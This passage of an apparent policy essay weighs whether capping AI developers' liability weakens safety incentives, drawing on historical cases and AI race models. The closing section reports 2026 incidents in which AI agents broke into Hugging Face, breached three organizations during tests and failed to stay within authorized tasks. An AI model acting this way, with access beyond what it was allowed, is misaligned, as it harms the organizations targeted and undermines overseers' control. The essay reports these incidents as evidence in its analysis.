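The accident model treats a firm as a single decision-maker, but the people who run it may care more about their own money than the company's. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran tested this in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021) by studying bankers in nineteenth-century New England, who could be personally liable for some of their bank's losses. Under the old law, much of what a banker's wife owned became his when they married, so his creditors could take it. New laws then protected wives' property,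 but only for couples who married after the change.

Two bankers in the same state could therefore have different amounts at stake because of their wedding dates. Koudijs and colleagues studied banks from 1867 to 1880. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, were more likely to break lending rules, and kept renewing loans to borrowers who couldn't repay. When a long depression began in 1873, these banks lost more capital and deposits. The effect was strongest among bankers with wealthy wives, who gained most from the protection.

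Men who married later were also younger on average, and younger bankers may take more risks, but that would not easily explain why the wife's wealth mattered. The bigger difficulty is that a banker who might lose his house had a direct reason to be careful, whereas the head of an AI company is usually not personally liable for its debts. A cap on the company's liability would affect him mainly through the value of his shares.

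That can still be a great deal of money for founders who hold most of their wealth in the company. A cap that kept the company out of bankruptcy would protect them much as the marriage laws protected the bankers.

### Offshore oil and Deepwater Horizon

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil in Alaska. The Act makes an offshore operator strictly liable for a spill. The operator must pay the whole cost of removing the oil, but the Act originally capped its liability for other damages, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million. The government has since raised the cap for inflation, to about $168 million in 2023.

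The operator loses the cap if it caused the spill through gross negligence or willful misconduct, or by breaking a federal safety, construction or operating rule. Violations by its employees and contractors count too. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to cooperate with the clean-up. The Act leaves states free to impose further liability under their own laws, and it doesn't limit fines.

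On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. BP soon waived the liability cap and agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. In 2014 a federal judge found the company grossly negligent, so it would have lost the cap anyway. By 2018 BP put its total cost at about $65 billion, including clean-up, fines and compensation.

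Critics of caps often compare the $65 billion with the $75 million, but this exaggerates what the cap would have saved, because much of the money went on clean-up and fines that the Act never limited. Even so, a company that could have relied on the cap would have owed coastal businesses only a tiny fraction of their losses.

The case doesn't show that the cap caused the accident. BP could hardly have counted on a cap that it would lose if a contractor broke a safety rule, since deepwater drilling is subject to many such rules. For a company of BP's size, the law was closer to unlimited liability than the $75 million cap suggests, and the accident still happened. One accident can't show how many others the threat of liability prevented, or whether a cap that BP couldn't lose would have led to more.

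The Deepwater Horizon spill shows how much a large company can pay and survive. In 2016 a court approved a settlement of about $20.8 billion that BP could pay over many years out of future profits. An estimate of what BP could pay based on its cash at the time of the accident would have missed those payments. A flat $20 billion cap on all of BP's costs from the spill would have excused it from paying more than two-thirds of them.

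BP's customers kept buying oil, though, whereas an AI developer might have little future income left to pay victims with.

Small drillers may be judgment-proof for damages well below any cap. Judson Boomhower's work on Texas producers suggests that requiring such firms to post bonds can reduce environmental damage.

### Why the results differ

Limited liability did the most visible good where the people who lost the right to sue could take more care themselves. Private pilots can do a great deal to avoid a crash, and the fall in aircraft accidents came from them. A woman in labor depends almost entirely on the people treating her, and people living near a chemical plant can't control what it releases. The aircraft result is therefore weak evidence about a product whose victims have no control over it.

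The results also fit Trout's point that market pressure protects a firm's customers better than it protects outsiders. A 2010 review by Polinsky and Shavell, cited by Frakes and Jena, found no convincing evidence that product liability made companies more careful than market pressure already did. Where that is true, a cap may do little harm. But people who live beside a landfill are seldom the polluter's customers, and most of them don't know which company's chemicals are in the ground.

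The general aviation fleet had 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone, enough for researchers to detect a change of about a tenth. AI catastrophes would be too rare to provide such data. Suppose six developers each have a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, as the firm in the running example does when it runs the safety program. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe would be about 55%. If a cap led all six to drop the program, that chance would still be 30%. Two decades without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the cap was harmless.

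The effect of a liability cap is especially hard to isolate in nuclear power. American commercial reactors have operated under the Price-Anderson cap from the start, so there is no uncapped group to compare them with, and serious accidents have been too rare to show a trend. Federal regulators also control how companies design and run the plants, so a good safety record could be due to regulation rather than the liability cap.

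Firms make their decisions with the same shortage of evidence. Doctors learn from many births and insurers can count claims, but an AI developer may never see the accident its safety spending is meant to prevent. That makes it easier to believe the spending is unnecessary. Liability can counter that belief only if managers think a catastrophe is possible.

Regulation helps explain the remaining differences. Doctors need licenses and private pilots must have a flight review every two years, even when their liability is capped. The clean-up law that Akey and Appel studied relied much more on making polluters pay afterward, and weakening that threat had a clear effect. Frontier AI currently looks more like the clean-up case, because the state laws on catastrophic risk deal mostly with transparency and reporting. If lawmakers adopted a cap before they had effective safety rules, less would replace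 the lost incentive to prevent accidents.

### How closely each setting resembles an AI catastrophe

The table ranks the settings by how closely they resemble the relevant case, a rare and very costly event that a company causes and that harms people outside its business, starting with the most similar. The ranking is a judgment about similarity only, and the research is sometimes better for the less similar settings.

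| Setting | Who suffers the harm | How often it happens | What followed limited liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Mostly people living nearby | Extremely rarely | No usable comparison |
| Offshore oil | Workers, coastal businesses and residents | Large spills are rare | One disaster, in which the cap did not hold |
| Subsidiaries' pollution | People living nearby, and the public | Continuously, with occasional huge clean-ups | Toxic releases up 5% to 9% |
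| New England banks | Depositors and other creditors | Mostly in financial crises | More risk-taking and larger losses |
| Accidental deaths | Customers, patients and bystanders | Daily | Fewer deaths overall, with mixed effects by type of reform |
| Medical malpractice | Patients | Daily | From no clear change to 6% more preventable complications |
| Private aircraft | Mostly pilots and passengers | Daily | Accidents down 11% to 14% |

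Offshore oil ranks above pollution because a blowout is a sudden disaster that can cost tens of billions of dollars. But Akey and Appel's pollution study is stronger evidence because it compares thousands of companies, while the oil case has no comparison group. The bank study comes next because it covers losses that appeared only in a crisis, even though the banks were tiny by modern standards and their depositors had chosen to do business with them. Someone who thinks AI disasters will mostly hurt a developer's own business customers could reasonably rank the malpractice and aircraft studies higher.

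Applying any of these percentages directly to AI would be a mistake. *Bestfoods* removed a parent's liability only in some cases and only when its subsidiary couldn't pay, while a $20 billion cap would remove four-fifths of what a developer with $100 billion could lose in a large catastrophe. The effect on safety spending could well be greater than at the chemical plants, particularly if the developer had no regulator to satisfy. If a cap raised the developer's 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe by a relative 5% to 9%, expected harm would grow by $0.125 billion to $0.225 billion a year, far less than the $2.5 billion if the firm dropped the safety program.

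## How a cap could speed up a race between developers

For doctors and chemical plants, the main burden of safety precautions is their cost. For a frontier developer, the delay may matter too, because a rival can release a better model while the developer is still testing its own. If being first is valuable enough, a developer may skip a precaution it could easily afford. The damages it might owe are one reason not to, so capping them could make developers race harder. How much harder depends on how large those damages are compared with the benefit of being first.

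### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents an early and influential model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

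Only the winner's safety matters, and the winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s · e to it, so it gains ε · s · e/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

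s = μ/(e · n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each has less to lose by cutting safety, because it probably wasn't going to win anyway.

The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2, so that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as differences in safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
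| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of precaution depends on the size of its lead, so it takes few precautions when a rival is close.

More teams also usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than safety. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals. Lower enmity greatly reduces the danger. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, halving enmity (e) cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

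### Adding damages to the race

In this model, a disaster costs the winner its prize but no damages. Suppose the winner must also pay damages equal to k times the prize. With e at 1, winning is now worth s − (1 − s) · k, because it may bring a bill, and each small cut in safety costs (1 + k)/n instead of 1/n. When no team knows anyone's capability, a team stops cutting at

s = μ/n + k/(1 + k)

Damages therefore raise every team's safety by k/(1 + k), up to a maximum safety of 1. Suppose the prize, the value today of leading the market for advanced AI, is $1,000 billion. With five teams and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is 60% without liability. It falls to 58% if the winner can lose $20 billion in damages, 51% if it can lose $100 billion, and 27% if it can lose $500 billion. The inputs are invented, but the results show that the deterrent effect of damages depends on their size relative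 to the prize.

A smaller prize would also make the same damages a larger share of the winner's gain. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits. If the winner gave away half of the $1,000 billion, $100 billion in damages would be a fifth of what it kept, instead of a tenth.

### The safety program and a $1,000 billion prize

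The safety program in the running example halves a 1% yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. Suppose it costs no money but takes time. Skipping it adds half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, so a developer that could lose $100 billion expects to pay another $0.5 billion in damages. If the prize for winning the race is $1,000 billion, each extra percentage point in the chance of winning is worth $10 billion. Skipping the program therefore pays if it raises the developer's chance of winning by more than 0.05 percentage points.

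| Most the developer can lose in damages | Extra expected damages from skipping | Gain in the chance of winning above which skipping pays |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.01 percentage points |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.05 points |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | 0.25 points |
| $2,000 billion | $10 billion | 1 point |

A $20 billion cap changes this developer's decision only when skipping the program would gain it between 0.01 and 0.05 points. For a smaller gain it runs the program even with the cap, and for a larger one it skips the program even without a cap. If skipping gained a full point, deterring the developer would take $2,000 billion in damages, four times the harm. Paying victims in full would not be enough, so courts would have to add punitive damages of the kind Weil proposes.

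*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how long a delay these sums would justify. It models three labs competing for a commercial prize, where a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If the labs are level, a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. At that rate, a developer with $100 billion at stake would accept a delay of about 22 hours to run the program. It would accept less than five hours under a $20 billion cap, and four or five days with the full $500 billion at stake.

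Gan chose the value of a head start to fit an assumed racing speed rather than measuring it. But even if a head start mattered only a tenth as much, $100 billion of liability exposure would lead a developer to delay by about nine days. If making a model safe took three months, damages alone would give the developer little reason to wait that long.

The calculation leaves out the prize that a developer would probably lose in a catastrophe. If the developer has a one-in-three chance of winning $1,000 billion, an extra 0.5% chance of losing everything lowers its expected winnings by about $1.7 billion, more than three times the expected damages. Counting this loss, it would accept about four days of delay without the cap and a little over three with it. A cap removes only a small part of the reason to be careful if the catastrophe would end the developer's business anyway. It removes more if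 it lets the developer survive and still compete for the prize.

### Trout's account of the race for market share

Trout considers this race one of the industry's main distortions. He notes that in 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, so they evidently expected a very large market. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 150% of its revenue on research and development. Many of the people in charge also seem to believe that the winner may decide humanity's future, which for them makes winning worth more than even $1 trillion.

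He doesn't claim that competition always makes products less safe. A company that stopped its models from inventing facts would win customers, so competition should encourage research on that problem. Work on preventing rare catastrophes doesn't reliably win customers, and it may pay off too late for a start-up that has promised its investors fast growth.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, also finds that competition can help. The model covers everyday AI errors but not catastrophic risks, and its AI provider sells to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use chatbots. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because it collects only part of the benefit. Making the provider liable for accidents gives similar results, probably because it can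 pass the cost on in its fees. This doesn't extend to strangers hurt in a catastrophe, because they have no contract with the provider.

Trout argues that developers neglect the risk of catastrophe, citing reports that they rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release. He also notes that OpenAI disbanded its team working on the control of superhuman AI. In one survey, 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The share who wanted a "much" higher priority was smaller when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions.

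This is better evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks than of why they do. A company may neglect catastrophes because it thinks they are unlikely, even if no rival is close. Developers have also held back some models since Trout wrote.

Trout adds that start-ups may fear falling behind more than they fear a lawsuit. If growth stalls, investors can leave, and the founders may have to sell or close the company. He draws on a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm can fail either because its profits are poor or because it owes damages. When poor profits are the greater danger, the firm takes even less care than it would because of its limited assets alone. A cap would then change its behavior less, because damages aren't its main worry.

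### How one developer's choice affects its rivals

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, describe how one company can cut its precautions to move faster, leading its rivals to cut theirs to keep up. The companies end up in roughly the same relative positions, but with more dangerous systems. Askell and colleagues think drug companies mostly avoid this because regulation, lawsuits and customers have made safety failures expensive.

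They set out the decision as a choice between two companies that can each be careful or cut corners. Let p be the chance a company gives to its rival being careful. The company gets a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only it cuts corners, and d if both do. It is careful when

p · a + (1 − p) · b > p · c + (1 − p) · d

Damages make cutting corners less attractive by lowering c and d. A cap raises them again.

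Suppose that skipping the safety program while its rival runs it raises a developer's chance of winning by 0.03, which is worth $0.3 billion. If only the rival skips it, the developer loses $0.3 billion from its lower chance of winning and another $0.3 billion because investors lose confidence. If both skip it, neither gains an advantage. Relative to the case where both run the program, a is 0 and b is −$0.6 billion.

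With $100 billion at stake, skipping the program adds $0.5 billion in expected damages, so c is −$0.2 billion and d is −$0.5 billion. The developer runs the program if it thinks the chance that its rival will also run it is more than one in three. Under a $20 billion cap, c is $0.2 billion and d is −$0.1 billion, and the developer skips the program whatever it expects its rival to do. If both companies skip it, expected harm rises by $5 billion a year and neither is closer to winning.

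With higher liability, then, two developers can both stay careful if they trust each other enough, but a low cap can remove that possibility. A cap can also affect a developer it doesn't cover. If everyone knows that the capped company will skip the program, its uncapped rival with $100 billion at stake will skip it too.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. It is harder to say whether a board of directors would do the same with billions of dollars at stake.

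Earlier models include other penalties for cutting corners. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an unsafe team risks a setback that affects only itself, and this risk grows the more often it ignores precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others discover a team's unsafe conduct, after which nobody adopts its product. Discovery could deter more than damages do, and it doesn't require a disaster to happen first. If discovery cost a developer half of a $1,000 billion market, a 0.1% chance of it would matter as much as the extra damages from skipping the program with $100 billion at stake.

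### Whether developers could slow down together

Gan compares a race with a speed limit that binds every lab. His model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions that he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He then calculates what would happen under different incentives:

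- If each lab counted all of the danger that its own research adds, instead of a third of it, the chance of catastrophe would be 33%.
- If arriving early brought no advantage in the contest for the prize, it would be 12%.
- If a common rule set the speed that was best for the three labs together, it would be 6%, and the period would last 69 months.

Gan doesn't model damages, but a lab that had to compensate its rivals for their losses would take into account much more of the danger it adds. The 33% figure suggests liability could help a lot even while the prize remains, though much less than a common rule. Liability to the public, whose losses the model leaves out, could help more. But the catastrophe in the model destroys every lab's stake, so there might be nobody left to pay damages. Liability, and therefore a cap on it, matters most for disasters that the developer survives.

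He also finds that labs respond to better safety by moving faster. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%, because the labs would put more into capability research as well. For the same reason, he doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, will slow the race.

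Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down without a rule. Each can watch the other and change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances steadily. If the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The companies always race when the risk is low and wait for safety knowledge to catch up when it is high. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

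Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier if companies bore any of society's losses as well as their own. Liability makes them bear some of those losses, so a cap would widen the range of risks at which they always race.

In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to each other. Frontier developers release many AI models, so the newer result about secrecy probably fits them better, unless a single breakthrough decides the race. Askell and colleagues think liability would do little in that case, because a company that suddenly gained a decade's lead could win more than any court could take from it, and the courts might act too slowly.

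### Rivals abroad

Some competitors are beyond the reach of American courts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few of those programs could afford to train a frontier model today, but one incautious program might be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its own developers if it thinks others won't do the same. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily.

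Developers make the same argument about each other. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, quotes Elon Musk, who said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realized "it's happening whether I do it or not."

The two-company example supports part of this objection. An American developer that is certain its foreign rival will skip the safety program skips it too, even with $100 billion at stake. In that case, liability that covers only one of them adds no safety, though it still compensates victims.

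But a cap would do little to help the American developer win. For a developer that skips the program, and so has a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, a $20 billion cap reduces expected damages by $0.8 billion a year, which is a small sum for a leading developer. On Gan's figures, it would shorten the delay a developer would accept for safety by less than a day. Anyone who thinks liability would make the United States lose the race to China must believe that developers respond strongly to sums like these. If developers do, a cap would also make American ones noticeably less careful. The objection is stronger when liability would stop an American company from releasing a model at all, as full strict liability sometimes could.

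A cap for everyone would also protect any foreign rivals that have assets in the United States.

Friedman raises a different worry, that a catastrophe could bankrupt an American developer and let foreign competitors acquire its technology and staff. The government could prevent such an acquisition by controlling the sale, without limiting what the company owes.

### Equal liability and larger models

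Among American developers, liability may slow everyone without changing who is ahead. In Gan's model, only differences in arrival dates affect who wins the prize, so delaying every lab by a month would not change any lab's chances. This answers the complaint that liability would make a particular company lose its lead. But each developer still decides for itself, and equal liability only makes it less tempting to race ahead of the others. Gan finds that one lab's restraint reduces the danger much less than a rule that binds every lab.

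The same law also puts different amounts at risk for different developers. If OpenAI could pay $67 billion, damages would deter it from skipping the program only for gains of up to about 0.03 points. For a company able to pay $300 billion, as Google may be, the limit is 0.15 points. Uncapped liability therefore leaves the poorer company with more reason to race. A $20 billion cap would remove this difference, but only by lowering the limit to 0.01 points for both companies.

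Under a fixed cap, damages also stop growing once the harm exceeds the cap. Suppose a developer's current model has a 1% yearly chance of doing $20 billion of harm, and its next model would have the same chance of doing $100 billion. Without a cap, if the developer could pay $100 billion, releasing the next model would raise its expected damages from $0.2 billion to $1 billion a year. Under a $20 billion cap, they would stay at $0.2 billion, so liability would give the developer no added reason to delay the release.

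If the larger model also doubled the chance of catastrophe, the capped developer would expect to pay another $0.2 billion a year, and the uncapped developer another $1.8 billion. Lawmakers could make the cap rise with the computing power used in training, but that would treat careful and careless developers alike, as would a fee based on computing power.

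## Whether remote liability changes what developers build and release

A liability cap can make a developer race harder or test less only if the damages it removes were already influencing the developer. Nobody has yet paid damages for an AI catastrophe, so a developer's leaders have to weigh hypothetical damages against costs and rivals they deal with every week, and some may give the damages little thought.

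### Why leaders may discount the danger

Trout reviews research finding that people tend either to round a very small chance down to zero or to give it far too much weight, and that they think an event is more likely if they can easily recall one like it. Researchers have found the same biases in company managers. Older firms handle rare risks better in industries that have already had disasters, but frontier AI has had no such disaster.

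The industry may also attract optimists. Founders of technology start-ups are unusually confident and willing to take risks, partly because venture capitalists accept many failures in exchange for a few enormous successes. Competition may favor the most optimistic founders. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize, which economists call the winner's curse. Trout thinks the company that builds the most powerful agents first is likely to be the one that most underestimated their dangers. The company would soon correct its estimate if accidents happened every week, but not if they happened once in a century.

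Suppose the true yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and six developers each estimate it. Their estimates center on the true figure, with about two-thirds falling between a third of it and three times it. The lowest of the six would then be about 0.25%. A developer that believes this estimate and has $100 billion at stake would value the safety program in the running example at $0.125 billion a year instead of $0.5 billion. A $20 billion cap would lower that to $0.025 billion. The cap still removes four-fifths of the incentive, but the low estimate had already reduced it by three-quarters.

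Hired managers may also leave before anything goes wrong. A chief executive who stays for five years has a 4.9% chance of facing a catastrophe without the program and a 2.5% chance with it. Skipping it saves the company $7.5 billion over those years, and the executive will probably never have to answer for the decision. This matters less where founders expect to stay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-offering documents, thezvi expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. Short tenures and overconfident founders may therefore be problems at different companies.

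Courts add a further delay. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years, or even decades, can pass between the filing of a claim and the final judgment. If damages came due ten years after a catastrophe, and the company discounted future payments by 10% a year, a $100 billion bill would have a present value of about $39 billion. The program would then be worth $0.19 billion a year. Shareholders would lose money sooner, because the share price would fall as soon as investors expected a large bill, but the fall would reflect only the discounted amount.

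Trout argues that start-ups may fear falling behind more than they fear a lawsuit. Studies of airline safety and workplace injuries give this some support, since companies with thin profit margins had worse records. Even a rich developer can face this pressure. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that its customers mostly pay for what they use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. If damages were instead the most likely cause of bankruptcy, owners might take more care than society needs, to protect their future profits, but no leading developer seems to be in that position yet.

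These forces are behind Trout's view that having to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents would not change how Sam Altman and Elon Musk behave. That view rests on intuition, but Anthropic has since provided a rough test of it, because its cash has grown to more than twice the whole company's value in 2025. If damages mattered a great deal, Anthropic should have become more cautious as it grew richer. But its models also became more capable, which is itself a reason for caution, so nobody can tell whether any added caution came from having more money to lose.

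Doubts about deterrence also weaken one of the main arguments for caps. If leaders pay no attention to damages from a catastrophe, capping those damages won't persuade them to release useful models they would otherwise withhold. The cap would then affect only how much victims receive.

### Losses that a cap leaves in place

A developer that caused a catastrophe would lose more than damages. Customers might leave and regulators might shut down its models. Suppose these other losses reduced the value of the business by L. The safety program would then be worth 0.5% of L + K to the firm each year, and the firm would buy it for $1.5 billion if

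L + K > $300 billion

With $100 billion at stake in damages, Anthropic has reason to buy the program only if its other losses from a catastrophe (L) would exceed $200 billion. Under a $20 billion cap, L would have to exceed $280 billion. The cap therefore changes the decision only if L falls between those two sums, which are about 18% and 25% of Anthropic's value at its offer price. In a real catastrophe, L could easily exceed $280 billion, and Anthropic would then have reason to buy the program with or without the cap. The cap would still reduce the value of every equally effective measure by $0.4 billion a year, so the company would drop some of the most expensive ones.

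All this assumes that the developer knows the risk. A developer that estimates the yearly chance at 0.25% would buy the program only if L + K exceeded $1.2 trillion, which is more than Anthropic's entire value at its offer price. In that case, underestimating the risk reduces safety spending far more than the cap does.

Regulation may be the most serious of these other threats. Five months before Anthropic sold its shares, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed to the government's ability to shut the company down. Companies can respond strongly once they have seen the consequences, as the nuclear industry did after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Public anger and stricter regulation hurt the profits of every American operator, and the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Trout considers this an unusually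 effective case of self-regulation. The institute had help from federal regulators, who could revoke a plant's license.

The operators had been required since 1975 to contribute to the cost of one another's accidents, but they created no effective body of this kind until an accident happened. The evidence covers only one industry and four years, but it suggests that companies respond much more to an accident they have seen than to the possibility of having to pay for a future one.

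Fear for an industry's reputation can also lead companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damaging facts about both began to come out. Other operators pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

A shared reputation weakens each developer's reason to be careful, because rivals bear part of the damage when it cuts corners. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could hurt the whole industry, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer therefore can't fully protect itself by being careful. Reputational losses also stop growing once a disaster is bad enough to close the company, so, like a liability cap, they give it no reason to turn a $500 billion disaster into a $250 billion one.

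A cap on damages leaves criminal law in place, and an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to an insurer or to shareholders. But executives now have little reason to expect prison for a catastrophe they didn't intend. The Hawley-Murphy bill would change that for hacking by AI agents.

### Liability and innovation in other industries

Several studies have measured how liability affects research and new products. They mostly concern lawsuits that companies had already faced or could foresee, so they are better evidence that firms respond to liability in general than that they respond to remote liability.

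Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They found that average liability costs raised research spending relative to a firm's size by 15%, for example from 4% of sales to about 4.6%, while very high liability costs reduced it. They explain the increase by arguing that firms design safer products to avoid being sued. But they compared different firms at one time, so some of the link may exist because innovative companies sell riskier products and pay more for insurance.

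Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, cite supporting evidence from their earlier work. When American states made it harder to sue doctors, inventors there filed fewer patents for medical devices, probably because doctors had less need for technology that prevents injuries.

That paper mainly studies a case in which liability did suppress innovation. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with such implants. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had far more money. Suppliers then began to withdraw their materials from makers of all kinds of implants. Galasso and Luo left out jaw and breast implants, the subject of most of the lawsuits, and found that patenting of other implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones,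 which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. DuPont's patenting didn't fall, since implants were a tiny part of its business. The version published in 2022 reports the same pattern.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients and others at least $4.1 billion a year, before counting any injuries that the withdrawal prevented.

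The implant case is the closest of these studies to remote liability, because suppliers abandoned products that nobody had yet sued them over. Galasso and Luo point out that it also resembles frontier AI, since a large company sells one general-purpose input to many industries and can avoid the riskiest ones. Suppose a developer earns $0.3 billion a year from biology laboratories, and their access accounts for half of its 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If the developer would lose $100 billion in a catastrophe, that access costs it $0.5 billion a year in expected damages, so it would withdraw. Under a $20 billion cap, the cost would be $0.1 billion and it would stay. Withdrawing is the better outcome unless the laboratories' work is worth more than the $2.5 billion a year in expected harm from their access.

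But the suppliers acted only after patients had sued DuPont, and they changed whom they sold to without changing how they made the polymer. A defender of caps can fairly use the 1998 exemption as evidence that limiting liability revives useful products. But the exemption protected companies that had no control over the finished device, whereas a frontier developer designs the model.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category. Applications recovered soon after the case ended, and other parts of the company's business were unaffected. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

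One reason for the delay is that lawyers often tell companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because plaintiffs can sometimes use the change as evidence that the old design was defective. An AI developer in court over a harmful model could have a similar reason to postpone a fix.

The device study also shows that lawsuits depend on public information. For two decades, American regulators kept injury reports on about 100 types of device out of their public database, which substantially affected how often companies faced lawsuits. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents could therefore strengthen liability as well as inform regulators.

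### What AI companies have disclosed and bought

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's share-offering documents list lawsuits over harm from its models among the risks to investors, so Anthropic has at least considered being sued. The length of a risk section is a poor measure of concern. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But the section written by Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, runs to 50,400.

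Companies write these sections largely to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits over hidden dangers. The documents are therefore a response to liability, but they don't change the products. They may also help victims. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect courts to find misuse of a model more foreseeable when its developer has acknowledged that it could happen, and foreseeability makes a negligence claim easier to win.

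Developers also use contracts and insurance to manage liability, mostly for harms that happen often. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI promised to cover certain copyright claims against their business customers. Trout reports that developers practically have to carry general liability and cyber insurance before large businesses will buy from them. But he thinks those policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any one claim. Developers may have little cover for a catastrophe because they don't worry about one or because insurers won't sell it, and we can't tell which from the insurance they buy.

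Lawsuits over individual users offer more direct evidence of a response. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and a week later the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. By autumn 2026 it faced a dozen lawsuits alleging wrongful death, mental distress or public nuisance, according to Axios. The timing suggests that the first lawsuit had some effect, but the heavy press coverage it brought could have led to the same change. Either way, OpenAI was responding to a named victim and a claim already in court.

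### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on powerful models in 2026, though this put them at some disadvantage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to the tasks it was authorized to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

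The reported reasons for these decisions concern security and control of the models, not damages. Legal advice could still have been a cause. A company that paused for fear of being sued has good reason not to say so, because plaintiffs could use the statement to show that it knew of the danger. OpenAI was also under legal pressure over the break-in, and Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

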